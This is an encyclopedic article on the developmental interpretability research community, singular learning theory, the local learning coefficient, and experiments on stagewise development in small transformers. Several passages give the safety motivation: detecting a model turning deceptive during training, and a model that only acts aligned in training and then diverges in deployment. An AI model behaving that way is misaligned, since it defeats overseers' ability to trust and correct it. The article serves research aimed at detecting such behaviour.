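# DevInterp: the developmental interpretability community and its research on singular learning theory

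## Summer 2023: the theory, the summit and the founding agenda

DevInterp, short for developmental interpretability, is a research programme that studies how structure forms inside neural networks while they train. Its tools come from singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics founded by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The name also refers to the researchers and to the website where they list their papers and describe themselves as "a research community studying how neural networks develop". The programme began in mid-2023 as a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In *Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland (2023) said the aim was to build tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities.

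### Loss, posterior and learning coefficient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss measures how badly the network predicts at a given setting of those numbers, and the loss landscape is the loss as a function of all of them. Standard training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts at a random point in the landscape and takes small steps downhill, each computed from a small batch of examples, until it ends at a single setting of the weights.

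SLT is about a different kind of learning, Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting w. It starts from a prior φ(w) and, after n examples, reweights each setting by how well it predicted them. The resulting posterior is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, but SLT provides theorems about where its probability concentrates.

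Most of the classical theorems on that question assume a regular model, one in which two different parameter settings never give the same predictions and any small change to the parameters changes the predictions. (In technical terms, the model is identifiable, and its Fisher information matrix has only positive eigenvalues at every parameter setting.) A model that breaks either condition is singular, and neural networks break both. With the common ReLU activation, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights going out leaves the function unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that such scaling symmetries are enough to make a network singular. He found it more interesting that different regions of the landscape have different kinds of slack, or degeneracy,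 and that Bayesian learning trades degeneracy off against accuracy.

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures degeneracy by volume. Take a minimum of the loss and ask how much of the nearby parameter space has a loss within ε of it. Call that volume V(ε). Watanabe showed that as ε shrinks the volume follows a power law, V(ε) ~ ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor in some cases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give an informal reading: λ is the number of extra bits one needs to specify the low-loss region each time the permitted error halves. A low λ means a roomy minimum and, in this sense, a simple solution. (Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, and the DevInterp researchers often used that name in 2023.)

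For the two-parameter loss L = w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. This is the regular case, where λ equals half the number of parameters.

The loss L = w₁²·w₂² comes from a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the right answer is always zero. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross made of the two axes, and the low-loss region surrounds all four arms. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, that region has area 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power of ε is ½, so λ = 1/2, and this time the logarithmic factor appears. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross-shaped region about 0.22, some 700 times as much.

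The volume law accounts for how changes to the network combine, which a simpler count of the directions in which the loss curves upward misses. As Filan described it, at some settings one can change the network in one way or in another, but not in both at once. At the centre of the cross the count is zero, as though the model had no parameters.

### Free energy and the sudden switch

The learning coefficient matters because, together with the loss, it decides which region of parameter space holds most of the posterior. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the (unnormalised) probability that collects there, so low free energy means high probability. For large n, Watanabe's formula gives

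F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the region's best point and λ is the learning coefficient there. A rough argument shows where the two terms come from. With n examples, the data can hardly separate settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, so everything within 1/n of the best loss counts more or less in full. By the volume law, that is a volume of about (1/n)^λ. Each setting in it carries a weight of about e^(−nL). Multiply the two, take minus the logarithm, and the formula drops out.

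Classical statistics has nearly the same formula, with half the number of parameters in place of λ. Carroll (2023) explains in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* that under the classical formula every parameter setting of a given model is equally complex, so the trade-off arises only when a statistician compares models. In a singular model, λ varies across regions of parameter space, so the trade-off arises between regions of the same model.

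Suppose region A has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, while region B has L = 0.05 and λ = 10. B is more accurate and A is simpler.

| Examples seen (n) | F of region A | F of region B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 119.1 | about 190 to 1 for A |
| 1,250 | 139.3 | 133.8 | about 230 to 1 for B |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 176.0 | about 10¹⁷ to 1 for B |

The switch comes near n = 1,120. It is abrupt because the probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), so adding 250 examples to a thousand is enough to change the odds from strongly favouring A to strongly favouring B. In SLT, a "phase transition" is a sudden shift of the posterior from one region of parameters to another, which need not be adjacent.

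The example treats the formula as exact, but the formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n. If those terms differed by 5 between the two regions, the switch would move by more than a hundred examples. Murfet told Filan that the neglected terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions from appearing at all in real systems, even toy ones, so researchers have to check whether they occur.

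### The summit in Berkeley

Until 2023 hardly anyone in AI safety had heard of SLT. Murfet and his Melbourne colleague Susan Wei had been investigating for some years how it could help explain deep learning, which he called "an extremely niche subject". Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask Murfet how SLT related to alignment. Murfet missed the first email, but Gietelink Oldenziel persisted. Murfet had read Norbert Wiener on the control of machines and thought the problem serious but not pressing, "because AI didn't work". He had since come to believe that AI was going to work, and the correspondence forced him to connect that belief with his earlier concern about control.

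He sketched an "SLT for Alignment Plan" for metauni, an online learning community he had founded. Meanwhile, Gietelink Oldenziel and Jesse Hoogland introduced the theory on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. The three of them and Stan van Wingerden then organised the 2023 Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit. They later reported roughly 140 online and 40 in-person attendees in their funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants.

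The summit opened on 19 June 2023 and ran for two weeks. Lin (2023) announced in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that the Topos Institute in Berkeley would live-stream the first week, a set of introductory lectures called the Primer. The organisers aimed these at anyone with a technical undergraduate degree. According to the workshop's other announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, the lectures would cover SLT, thermodynamics, catastrophe theory and algebraic geometry, with introductions to alignment and to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. Participants met at the Rose Garden Inn for the second week, which centred on the geometry behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues of small networks that store more features than they have neurons. The programme also included a weekend for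 building SLT-based tools.

The main claim of Watanabe's keynote address, that phase transitions dominate learning in modern networks, became the starting point of the agenda. On this account, the posterior can jump between qualitatively different configurations as information from more examples enters the weights. In the classical picture, the posterior is a bell curve that narrows steadily around the true parameter, with no such jumps.

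The recordings have served as the community's entry course ever since. In July the organisers advertised over 20 hours of lectures on the background material. In their funding proposal, they reported over 30 hours of recordings from the summit, which may include research talks from the second week. A reader of Carroll's introduction later found that the YouTube channel it linked to was gone. Carroll replied that the playlist had splintered and pointed to another channel that held the lectures.

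### The agenda

On 12 July the organisers published their plan, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, 2023). Mechanistic interpretability usually looks in a finished network for features and for circuits, the small groups of components that carry out a recognisable computation. The organisers proposed instead to follow the network through training and understand its structure "one phase transition at a time". They compared this to developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps that lead to it from the embryo.

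*Towards Developmental Interpretability* acknowledges in a footnote that half of this idea was already in print. Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, had argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, that people who study only the final state of a model are liable to tell just-so stories about it. A feature of a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that has no function. Saphra proposed a simple remedy, which was to apply the same analysis to the finished model and to several checkpoints, the copies saved during training.

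She gave an example from her own research, in which her team had found that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. The clusters could have been separate endpoints of training, or one could have been an earlier stage on the way to the other, and the final models alone could not show which. Checkpoints showed that models central to a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some models did move to the better cluster. Saphra also noted that observing training does not establish causes, which requires intervention. Two years later, by then a research fellow at Harvard, she made the same argument for studying training to Quanta Magazine (2025).

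When a commenter on the agenda brought up Saphra's essay, Hoogland agreed that the two overlapped and said the main difference was the agenda's emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. The case for the new programme over simply looking at checkpoints therefore depends on whether phase transitions are the right thing to organise the study around.

The four authors gave several reasons to think so. Researchers had already reported sudden changes during training. One of the two main examples was Olsson and colleagues' finding that language models abruptly acquire induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Transitions should also be easy to spot, since in physics some measurable quantities diverge at a transition while large-scale order emerges. Finally, transitions might be universal. Every mouse is unique, but the organs of all mice fit together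 in the same way. If networks likewise pass through standard transitions, findings about one network would carry over to others.

The second and third reasons depend on divergences and universality classes, which belong to what physicists call second-order transitions, where a system changes continuously through a critical point. The switch between regions A and B above is a first-order transition, in which the system jumps. SLT allows for both kinds, but nothing in the agenda shows that circuits form through second-order transitions. The agenda lists the link to universality classes among its open questions, along with what sort of mathematical object a "circuit" is and which susceptibilities (measures of how strongly a system responds to a small disturbance) would reveal a transition.

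A larger gap lies between the theory and actual training. SLT describes transitions in the posterior distribution as the number of examples grows, whereas the sudden changes that Olsson and others reported happen in a single network as SGD trains it. The authors conceded that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle. They conjectured that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions over training are also phase transitions in the sense of SLT. They argued that both arise from the geometry of the loss landscape, which shapes the path of SGD and the phases of the posterior. They said they had checked the relationship by hand in the toy models of superposition.

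A common cause is weaker than it sounds, because SGD may not follow the posterior. The posterior depends on volumes across the whole landscape and can shift to a distant region as soon as that region has the lower free energy, whereas SGD moves in small steps and may never get there. It is also unclear what in a training run should correspond to n. Carroll, writing just before the summit, called the relation between SGD and the posterior a key open problem for applying SLT to deep learning. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that the step from one to the other still had no rigorous justification, and that the 2023 proposal had been "quite a speculative" one. These gaps don't refute the conjecture, but they mean that most of the evidence for it would have to come from experiments.

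The modest hope for alignment was that, if the conjecture held, researchers could detect that a network's structure was changing, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and work out how it fitted with the existing structure. People who test or reverse-engineer models would then know when and where to look. Ideally, developers would intervene before a model became deceptive or acquired some other dangerous trait, or would abort the run. A more ambitious hope was based on an idea from logic, where in one model of computation a program is the same thing as the record of its own construction. The authors imagined reading the history of a network's transitions as such a record, and so recovering something like the program it runs.

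The plan had two phases. Phase 1 would be six months of "sanity checks". The team would finish analysing the toy models, do the same for induction heads, and then collect further examples, from vision to code, in which researchers already knew that the final network contained structure. In each case they would use the learning coefficient and other measures to look for transitions, save checkpoints there, try to sort the weights by role, and compare the results with the structure at the end of training. In Phase 2 they would build finer tools. In its Manifund proposal, the team asked for money for Phase 1 only, but predicted "concrete new techniques for AI alignment within the next two years".

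They listed the ways the agenda could fail, which they called the "Axes of Failure". Transitions might be too infrequent, since induction heads form in one but nearly everything else might accumulate gradually. They might be so frequent that some part of the network is always in transition and there is no way to tell which changes matter. They might be so large that each one involves most of the model and the whole network needs reinterpreting every time. Or the structures might be too isolated, each intelligible by itself but impossible to combine into an account of the final model.

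The authors offered evidence only against the objection that transitions are "too large". They cited work showing that networks can learn well when training is confined to a very low-dimensional subspace, and that many weights can be pruned from a trained network without much loss. The first finding supports their case less than it seems to, because a low-dimensional subspace can involve every weight. The pruning results bear more directly on whether a change is confined to a small part of the network. For "too infrequent", they gave a working hypothesis and promised to test it. When the group founded the nonprofit Timaeus that October, they said the strongest critique they had heard was the same concern, that nobody yet knew how common transitions are.

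In *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) invited people to a conference in Oxford from 5 to 12 November. They told applicants they did not have to share the organisers' belief that superintelligent AI seriously endangers humanity.

### First responses

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the authors had undersold their case. They had defended phase transitions as a useful way to organise interpretability, hypothesising that enough of a network's structure forms during them. Wentworth offered an argument from safety, which he called hand-wavy. Within a phase, a model changes slowly enough for people to see where its behaviour is heading and respond. At a transition, the change is sudden and extrapolation fails, so he thought safety work most needs to detect transitions.

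I think the authors' critics might grant that this is a better argument for alignment than the agenda's, because it does not depend on most structure forming in transitions.

A single dangerous transition would be enough, but a tool has to recognise it early enough to give warning, rather than only afterwards.

Mikhail Samin asked whether one could find the conditions for a transition before it happened. Samin's example was grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later, quite suddenly, learns the general rule. Samin wanted to know whether an observer could look at the network beforehand and see the algorithm it was going to grok. Samin suspected that the gradient points partly towards the right algorithm from early on, and that the algorithm grows in the weights for a long time before it is accurate enough to affect performance. If so, an observer who can see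 the algorithm only once performance improves has missed most of the process.

Murfet found the intuition reasonable but held no strong opinion on it. He replied that training and test performance are lagging indicators. In the team's limited experience, including with the toy models of superposition, the learning coefficient seemed to show that a transition was under way earlier than performance did. He didn't know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. He guessed that the information needed to understand the structure is present at the transition itself, so nobody would have to rewind training and watch it form step by step. That would help with interpretation but would not answer Samin's question about prediction.

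Samin had also asked whether such foresight would help people build more capable AI. Murfet's reply did not address this, but the team did in their Manifund proposal. They wrote that DevInterp, like other interpretability work, could inadvertently speed up capabilities, and they declined to say how. They judged the risk "quite low for the next year", were less confident about the longer term, and budgeted for a fellowship to assess it privately.

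## Late 2023 and 2024: Timaeus, the first tests and the first critics

In October 2023 the organisers of the summit announced Timaeus, a nonprofit that would use ideas from mathematics and the sciences to pursue breakthroughs in technical alignment. Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel made up the core team, and Murfet kept working with them from Melbourne. Timaeus later reported that it had started with four people and $145,000 and had grown to eight people and about $2.5 million in funding for 2025.

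In its first progress report, in early 2024, Timaeus named its two main uncertainties. The first had been whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities for networks of a useful size, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. The second had been how common phase transitions were and whether Timaeus could detect them. Work on both required a way to measure the learning coefficient of a trained network.

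### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can directly measure the volume of a low-loss region in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead look at how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander a little from where training left them. Their estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) is

λ̂(w\*) = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w\*)].

Here w\* is the trained parameter setting, n is the number of training examples, and Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples at the setting w. The number β, called the inverse temperature, says how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The samples come from a distribution that gives each setting a probability proportional to

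exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²),

so a setting is likely if its loss is low and it lies close to w\*. The number γ is the strength of the penalty on distance.

To draw the samples, the researchers start at w\* and run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step combines a small move down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, a pull back towards w\*, and random noise. The loss rises at first and then levels off. They discard the steps where it is still rising, average the loss over the rest, subtract the loss at w\*, and multiply the result by nβ.

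The volume law explains why this gives λ. The amount of parameter space whose loss exceeds the minimum by about u is proportional to u^(λ−1), and the sampler weights it by e^(−nβu). The average excess is then λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n. With a million examples, that makes nβ about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss means an LLC of about 720. If β were 1, the sampler would stay so close to the minimum that random features of the particular data set would matter as much as the shape of the loss landscape.

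The pull towards w\* keeps the measurement local. Without it, the sampler could drift into the basin of another minimum, and the average would describe the wrong region. If the sampler reached a lower loss than at w\*, the estimate could be negative, which happens in practice. If the pull is too strong, it swamps the gradient, and the samples reflect the pull more than the landscape. The rule in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) is to choose γ so that the samples cover the minimum's own volume but not nearby minima.

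That rule is hard to check in a large network, and the theory doesn't fully cover the method. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the version with a soft pull has the same λ as the original problem, and SGLD lacks the formal guarantees of older samplers because it uses random batches. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the "ad-hoc localizing term" and the many passes over the data that SGLD needs, and proposes a different measure of local volume that needs only a few samples.

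### Networks with known answers

The first version of the estimator had recovered the true coefficient only in toy models with two parameters. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested it on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's loss landscape is highly degenerate, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently derived its exact learning coefficient.

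Furman and Lau generated networks with random depths and widths, lowered the rank of about half the matrices, and compared the estimates with the theoretical values. The two agreed closely for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including when SGD had to find the minimum first. In the later version of their paper, Lau and colleagues list 545 such networks in six size classes, with 54 in the largest. Furman and Lau also found that, in a small ReLU network, SGLD gave almost exactly the same results as a slower sampler that uses the full data set at every step.

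This is good evidence that the estimator works where its results can be checked against a known true value. No one has derived that value for any deep nonlinear network, though, and Furman and Lau wrote that testing the estimator's accuracy on such networks would require new mathematics. Researchers who applied the method to transformers therefore relied more on the order of the estimates than on their exact values.

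### A transition in the posterior that SGD did not make

The founding conjecture was that most sudden changes in training are also phase transitions of the posterior. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using the small network from the summit. The network compresses six input features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them, so each feature has two weights that can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At many points where the loss is flat, the arrows end at the corners of a regular polygon. The network represents five of the features when the polygon is a pentagon and all six when it is a hexagon.

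The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.0482, but a higher λ, 8.5, because it fixes two more weights and a bias, each of which adds a half to λ. From these values, the free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples. So in this 18-parameter network, at least one phase transition in SLT's sense happens roughly where the theory predicts.

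Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the polygons and their variants, then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. But SGD never switched from pentagon to hexagon, which was the clearest transition in the posterior. They suggested that a high barrier may separate the two regions, or that the switch may be very unlikely at any one step.

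They proposed a one-way version of the conjecture, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every sudden transition in training has a posterior transition between the same two configurations, but a posterior transition need not have a counterpart in training. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for those two. However, the hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy, because for large enough n, a transition qualifies if the loss falls and λ rises. A run could meet that condition even if the posterior had nothing to do with why SGD moved.

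A commenter on the Timaeus announcement complained that people used "phase transition" too loosely. Many loss curves are S-shaped (flat, then steep, then flat again), and the commenter doubted that this shape showed a phase transition in the physicists' sense. Induction heads, for instance, might produce an S-curve because they have several parts that are useful only together, so each improves slowly until the others are in place. The commenter wanted authors to say whether they meant the shape of a curve or something more precise.

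One of Chen's co-authors replied by distinguishing transitions in training from transitions in the posterior, and conceded that nobody had yet established posterior transitions in networks beyond toy size. A few months later Timaeus switched to the term "developmental stages", explaining that the changes it had found were consistent with posterior transitions but not necessarily fast in terms of SGD steps.

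### Stages in two small transformers

Those changes came from two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a model with about 50,000 that learns linear regression from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training and put a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes inside the model that matched the stages. For the language model they found these:

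| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form, and the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model begins to learn from its context |
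| LM5 | from 17,000 | No significant change found |

The regression model first learned to ignore its context, then to use it, and then, over two long stages, became less reliable on unusually large inputs. Its fifth stage also showed nothing notable. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

Computing the LLC curve requires no advance knowledge of what the model will learn, which is its main advantage over measures built for a particular circuit. The match between stages and structure is weaker evidence, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after finding the stage boundaries, and with enough measures, some will change in almost any interval. They called the evidence preliminary and said that a causal link had yet to be shown.

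Two of their observations did not fit the original picture well. The induction circuit formed over two stages and about 10,000 steps, although induction heads had seemed to be the agenda's best example of a sudden transition. The circuit's future parts had also begun to interact in LM2, before any measurable change in attention patterns or outputs, which is close to what Samin had suspected about algorithms growing unseen.

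The LLC also fell in LM3 and in the third and fourth stages of the regression model, where performance on typical inputs was still improving. In the usual posterior transition, the posterior moves from a simple region to a more accurate and more complex one. If the new region is both more accurate and simpler, then to leading order it has the lower free energy at every n, so the posterior would not have favored the old one first. In the regression model, many weights near the output shrank to zero, which may explain part of the fall, but Hoogland and colleagues left a full explanation as an open problem.

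### From the whole network to single heads

One LLC for a whole network can show that something is changing but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) narrowed the measurement in two ways. They let SGLD move only the weights of one attention head, or they computed the loss on a different kind of data, such as computer code. They applied both to the same two-layer language model.

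Wang and colleagues plotted the LLC of each attention head over training, and a standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions. The two induction heads ended with nearly identical LLCs on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the examples on which the model's predictions worsened most without this head did involve more punctuation and syntax.

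Wang and colleagues' main discovery concerned "multigrams", common sequences of tokens that may have gaps in them. To measure how much information each head held about simple multigrams, they used the predictions of a one-layer transformer as the data, since such a model can learn only the simple ones. From about LM3, this information declined in certain first-layer heads, although those heads processed multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were shifting from simple patterns to supporting second-layer heads on harder ones.

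They tested the guess on a second-layer head that matches brackets. Removing the first-layer heads' contribution to it raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at the point in training where they expected the change of role. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. They had used the LLC to form a hypothesis about a circuit nobody had described, and an independent method then supported it, which is stronger evidence than a match between two curves. The result supports the agenda's aim of tracing a change to particular weights. It is weaker evidence about phase transitions, since the curves of different heads diverged gradually.

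### A general solution that fades

The closest match to the theory's trade-off came from models that learn one solution and later shift away from it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). A hidden rule, or task, links x to y within each sequence. They varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 32,768, and also trained a model on an unlimited supply of tasks.

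A model can do well either by memorising the training tasks and working out which one it is facing, or by using ridge regression, a standard method that works for any task. With few training tasks the models memorised them, and with very many they stayed with ridge regression. With a number in between, they approached ridge regression first and then moved towards memorising, losing some of their ability on new tasks.

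Earlier researchers could explain either the general solution by a preference for simplicity or the memorised one by a preference for accuracy. Carroll and colleagues argued that the balance between these preferences shifts during training, as it does in the free energy formula when n grows. Their LLC estimates fitted this account, with the memorised solution becoming more complex as the number of tasks rose.

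Because both solutions were known in advance, this is a cleaner test than the search for stages in a language model, but it still treats training time as if it were n. There are also other possible explanations. Carroll and colleagues cite Nguyen and Reddy's model of a similar effect in classification, in which the general method comes first simply because the network learns it faster.

### Billions of parameters

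All these networks were small. In its report on 2024, Timaeus said it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". It gave three reasons. Sampling is much like training with added noise, so anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. A few hundred samples were often enough for consistent measurements, even in large models. Finally, step sizes that adapt to each parameter, borrowed from the optimiser RMSProp, made the results less sensitive to the settings.

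*From Global to Local* (2025) gives the last point some separate support. It compared samplers on deep linear networks with 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and versions of SGLD based on RMSProp and Adam did better than the others, though less clearly in the smallest class. But consistent measurements can all be wrong in the same way, and billion-parameter language models have no known answers to check against. The claim is about efficiency and stability more than accuracy. Timaeus added that its results did not yet show that the methods would work at hundreds of billions of parameters, or that they would make AI safer.

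### Does SLT explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the theory answered the question people most wanted it to answer. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) focused on generalisation, the ability of a trained network to do well on new data. SLT does have a theorem that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the best achievable error by about λ/n. A network with a huge number of parameters can therefore generalise well if its λ is small.

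The theorem does not explain why λ should be small for the functions that describe the world correctly. The value of λ depends on how a network's parameters encode functions, so saying that a network favours functions with low λ means that it favours functions it can easily represent. Skalse called this a tautology when it is offered as the explanation of why networks favour simple functions.

Lau and colleagues accepted the point and built an example. Their model has one parameter w and computes w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the model is biased towards the lookup table. But they argued that the example is contrived, because the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a parameter that mixes two ready-made functions. They suggested that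 a low λ might go with simplicity in a more general sense for neural networks, but left that for future work.

They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum raised test accuracy and lowered the LLC, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. So the LLC tracks generalisation to some extent within one architecture, but the experiment doesn't explain why it should, which was Skalse's question.

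In the comments on Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one defender listed points that still needed proper mathematics but thought that SLT, informally, removed enough of the mystery. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, agreed that SLT did not yet explain everything people wanted explained, such as generalisation from finite samples, and thought Skalse should have said so at the start. He also argued that Skalse's own proposed solution was a study of learning in singular models, and therefore part of SLT. Even if it does count as SLT, the explanation has yet to be found.

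SLT's formulas become exact as the amount of training data goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* later objected that in networks with very many parameters, the error could be enormous for any realistic amount of data. The successful prediction in the toy model can't settle this, because 18 parameters are too few for the problem to show.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, was more favourable. In a review of the founding agenda, Kosoy called it "one of the most interesting extant AI alignment research agendas", because it tackles deep learning directly with a powerful mathematical tool and balances theory with experiment. Kosoy would have focused the agenda on generalisation instead of phase transitions, since alignment methods have to generalise correctly whether or not learning proceeds in jumps.

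Kosoy also named two missing pieces. One is the link between SGD and ideal Bayesian inference. Kosoy suggested studying a sampler that approaches the Bayesian answer in the limit, and looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long this takes, much as λ controls how much data a learner needs. None of the experiments above establishes that link, though the missing pentagon-to-hexagon switch shows why it matters.

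The other piece is what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general. Kosoy thought this might be a relation between λ and some independently justified measure of simplicity. Lau and colleagues would also need such a relation to answer Skalse.

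## 2025 and early 2026: how training data shape a model

The 2023 agenda focused on detecting when a network changes. During 2025 Timaeus turned to the training data, asking first which data produce a given structure and then how to choose data that produce a desired one. In the February 2025 position paper *You Are What You Eat*, Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues argued that alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's internal structure and, through it, how the model generalises. Two models with the same scores on every evaluation may still behave differently on new inputs.

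Hoogland (2025) developed the argument in a September talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Hoogland said that every alignment technique in use is an ordinary deep learning technique with different data. Training a model to predict internet text gives it general abilities, and the same kind of training on examples of good answers counts as safety fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers improves reasoning. Reinforcement learning on human preferences is called RLHF and is a standard way to improve chatbots' behaviour.

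In this account, training data determine a model's internal structure, which determines its behaviour, but neither can be inferred from the training loss. Two models can reach the same loss through different internal computations. They can also behave identically throughout training and diverge once deployed, as would an aligned model and one that only acts aligned during training. Hoogland wanted to use interpretability to tell such models apart, and a science of choosing data to make sure training produces the right one.

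The claim that only the data differ requires a broad definition of "data" that includes the reward, because RLHF also changes what training optimises. Even if data are the main way to shape a model, whether SLT is the best way to understand them depends on how well its tools work.

By October 2025, many researchers used "developmental interpretability" for any study of a model during training, with or without SLT. That month Hoogland restated what Timaeus meant by it. Researchers treat SGD as if it were Bayesian learning, use SLT to derive predictions and measuring instruments for the Bayesian process, and then apply these to networks trained with SGD. The first step, treating SGD as Bayesian learning, remained an assumption. Timaeus had started with development partly because the LLC is one number per model, so a curve over training holds far more information than a single measurement. Newer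 instruments give thousands of numbers for one finished model, and Hoogland now hoped to use them for control as well as interpretation.

### Susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak outside influence, such as how much it magnetises in a small magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied the idea to networks, with a small change in the training data as the outside influence. If q is the original data distribution and q′ is another one, such as computer code, the perturbed distribution is

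q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′,

where h is the share of new data.

They also need an observable, a quantity whose response they can measure. For a component C, such as one attention head, they use

φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w\*),

where L is the average loss on the original data and every weight outside C stays at its trained value. The average of φ_C over sampled weights, times nβ, is the component's own LLC. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ.

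Nobody has to retrain the model to find this rate. Let ΔL(w) be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. Adding a share h of new data multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), so settings that do relatively well on the new data gain weight. If those settings also tend to have a high φ_C, the average of φ_C rises. To first order, this gives

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL),

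where the covariance measures how the two quantities vary together across settings sampled from the original posterior.

Suppose the sampler finds only two settings, equally often. At the first, φ_C is 0.1 and ΔL is 0.5. At the second, φ_C is 0.3 and ΔL is 0.9. The covariance is 0.02, so χ = −0.02. With nβ = 30, the value Baker and colleagues used, replacing 1% of the data should lower the average of φ_C by 30 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.006. Reweighting the two settings directly gives the same answer to three decimal places.

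The new data can be a single token in its context, in which case ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss. After centring the values, Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as "expression", where changes to the head that damage the model overall also make the token less likely, as one would expect if the head helps to predict it. They interpret a positive value as "suppression", where the head itself makes the token less likely.

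They computed these values for the 16 attention heads of the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier studies of stages. The values form a response matrix with a row for each token in context and a column for each head. They then analyzed each layer separately with principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table.

The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads shared it, and it mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. In the data, it separated repeated sequences, which the circuit predicts, from word endings. The same split appeared in all four training runs. A third component partly matched the heads that close brackets.

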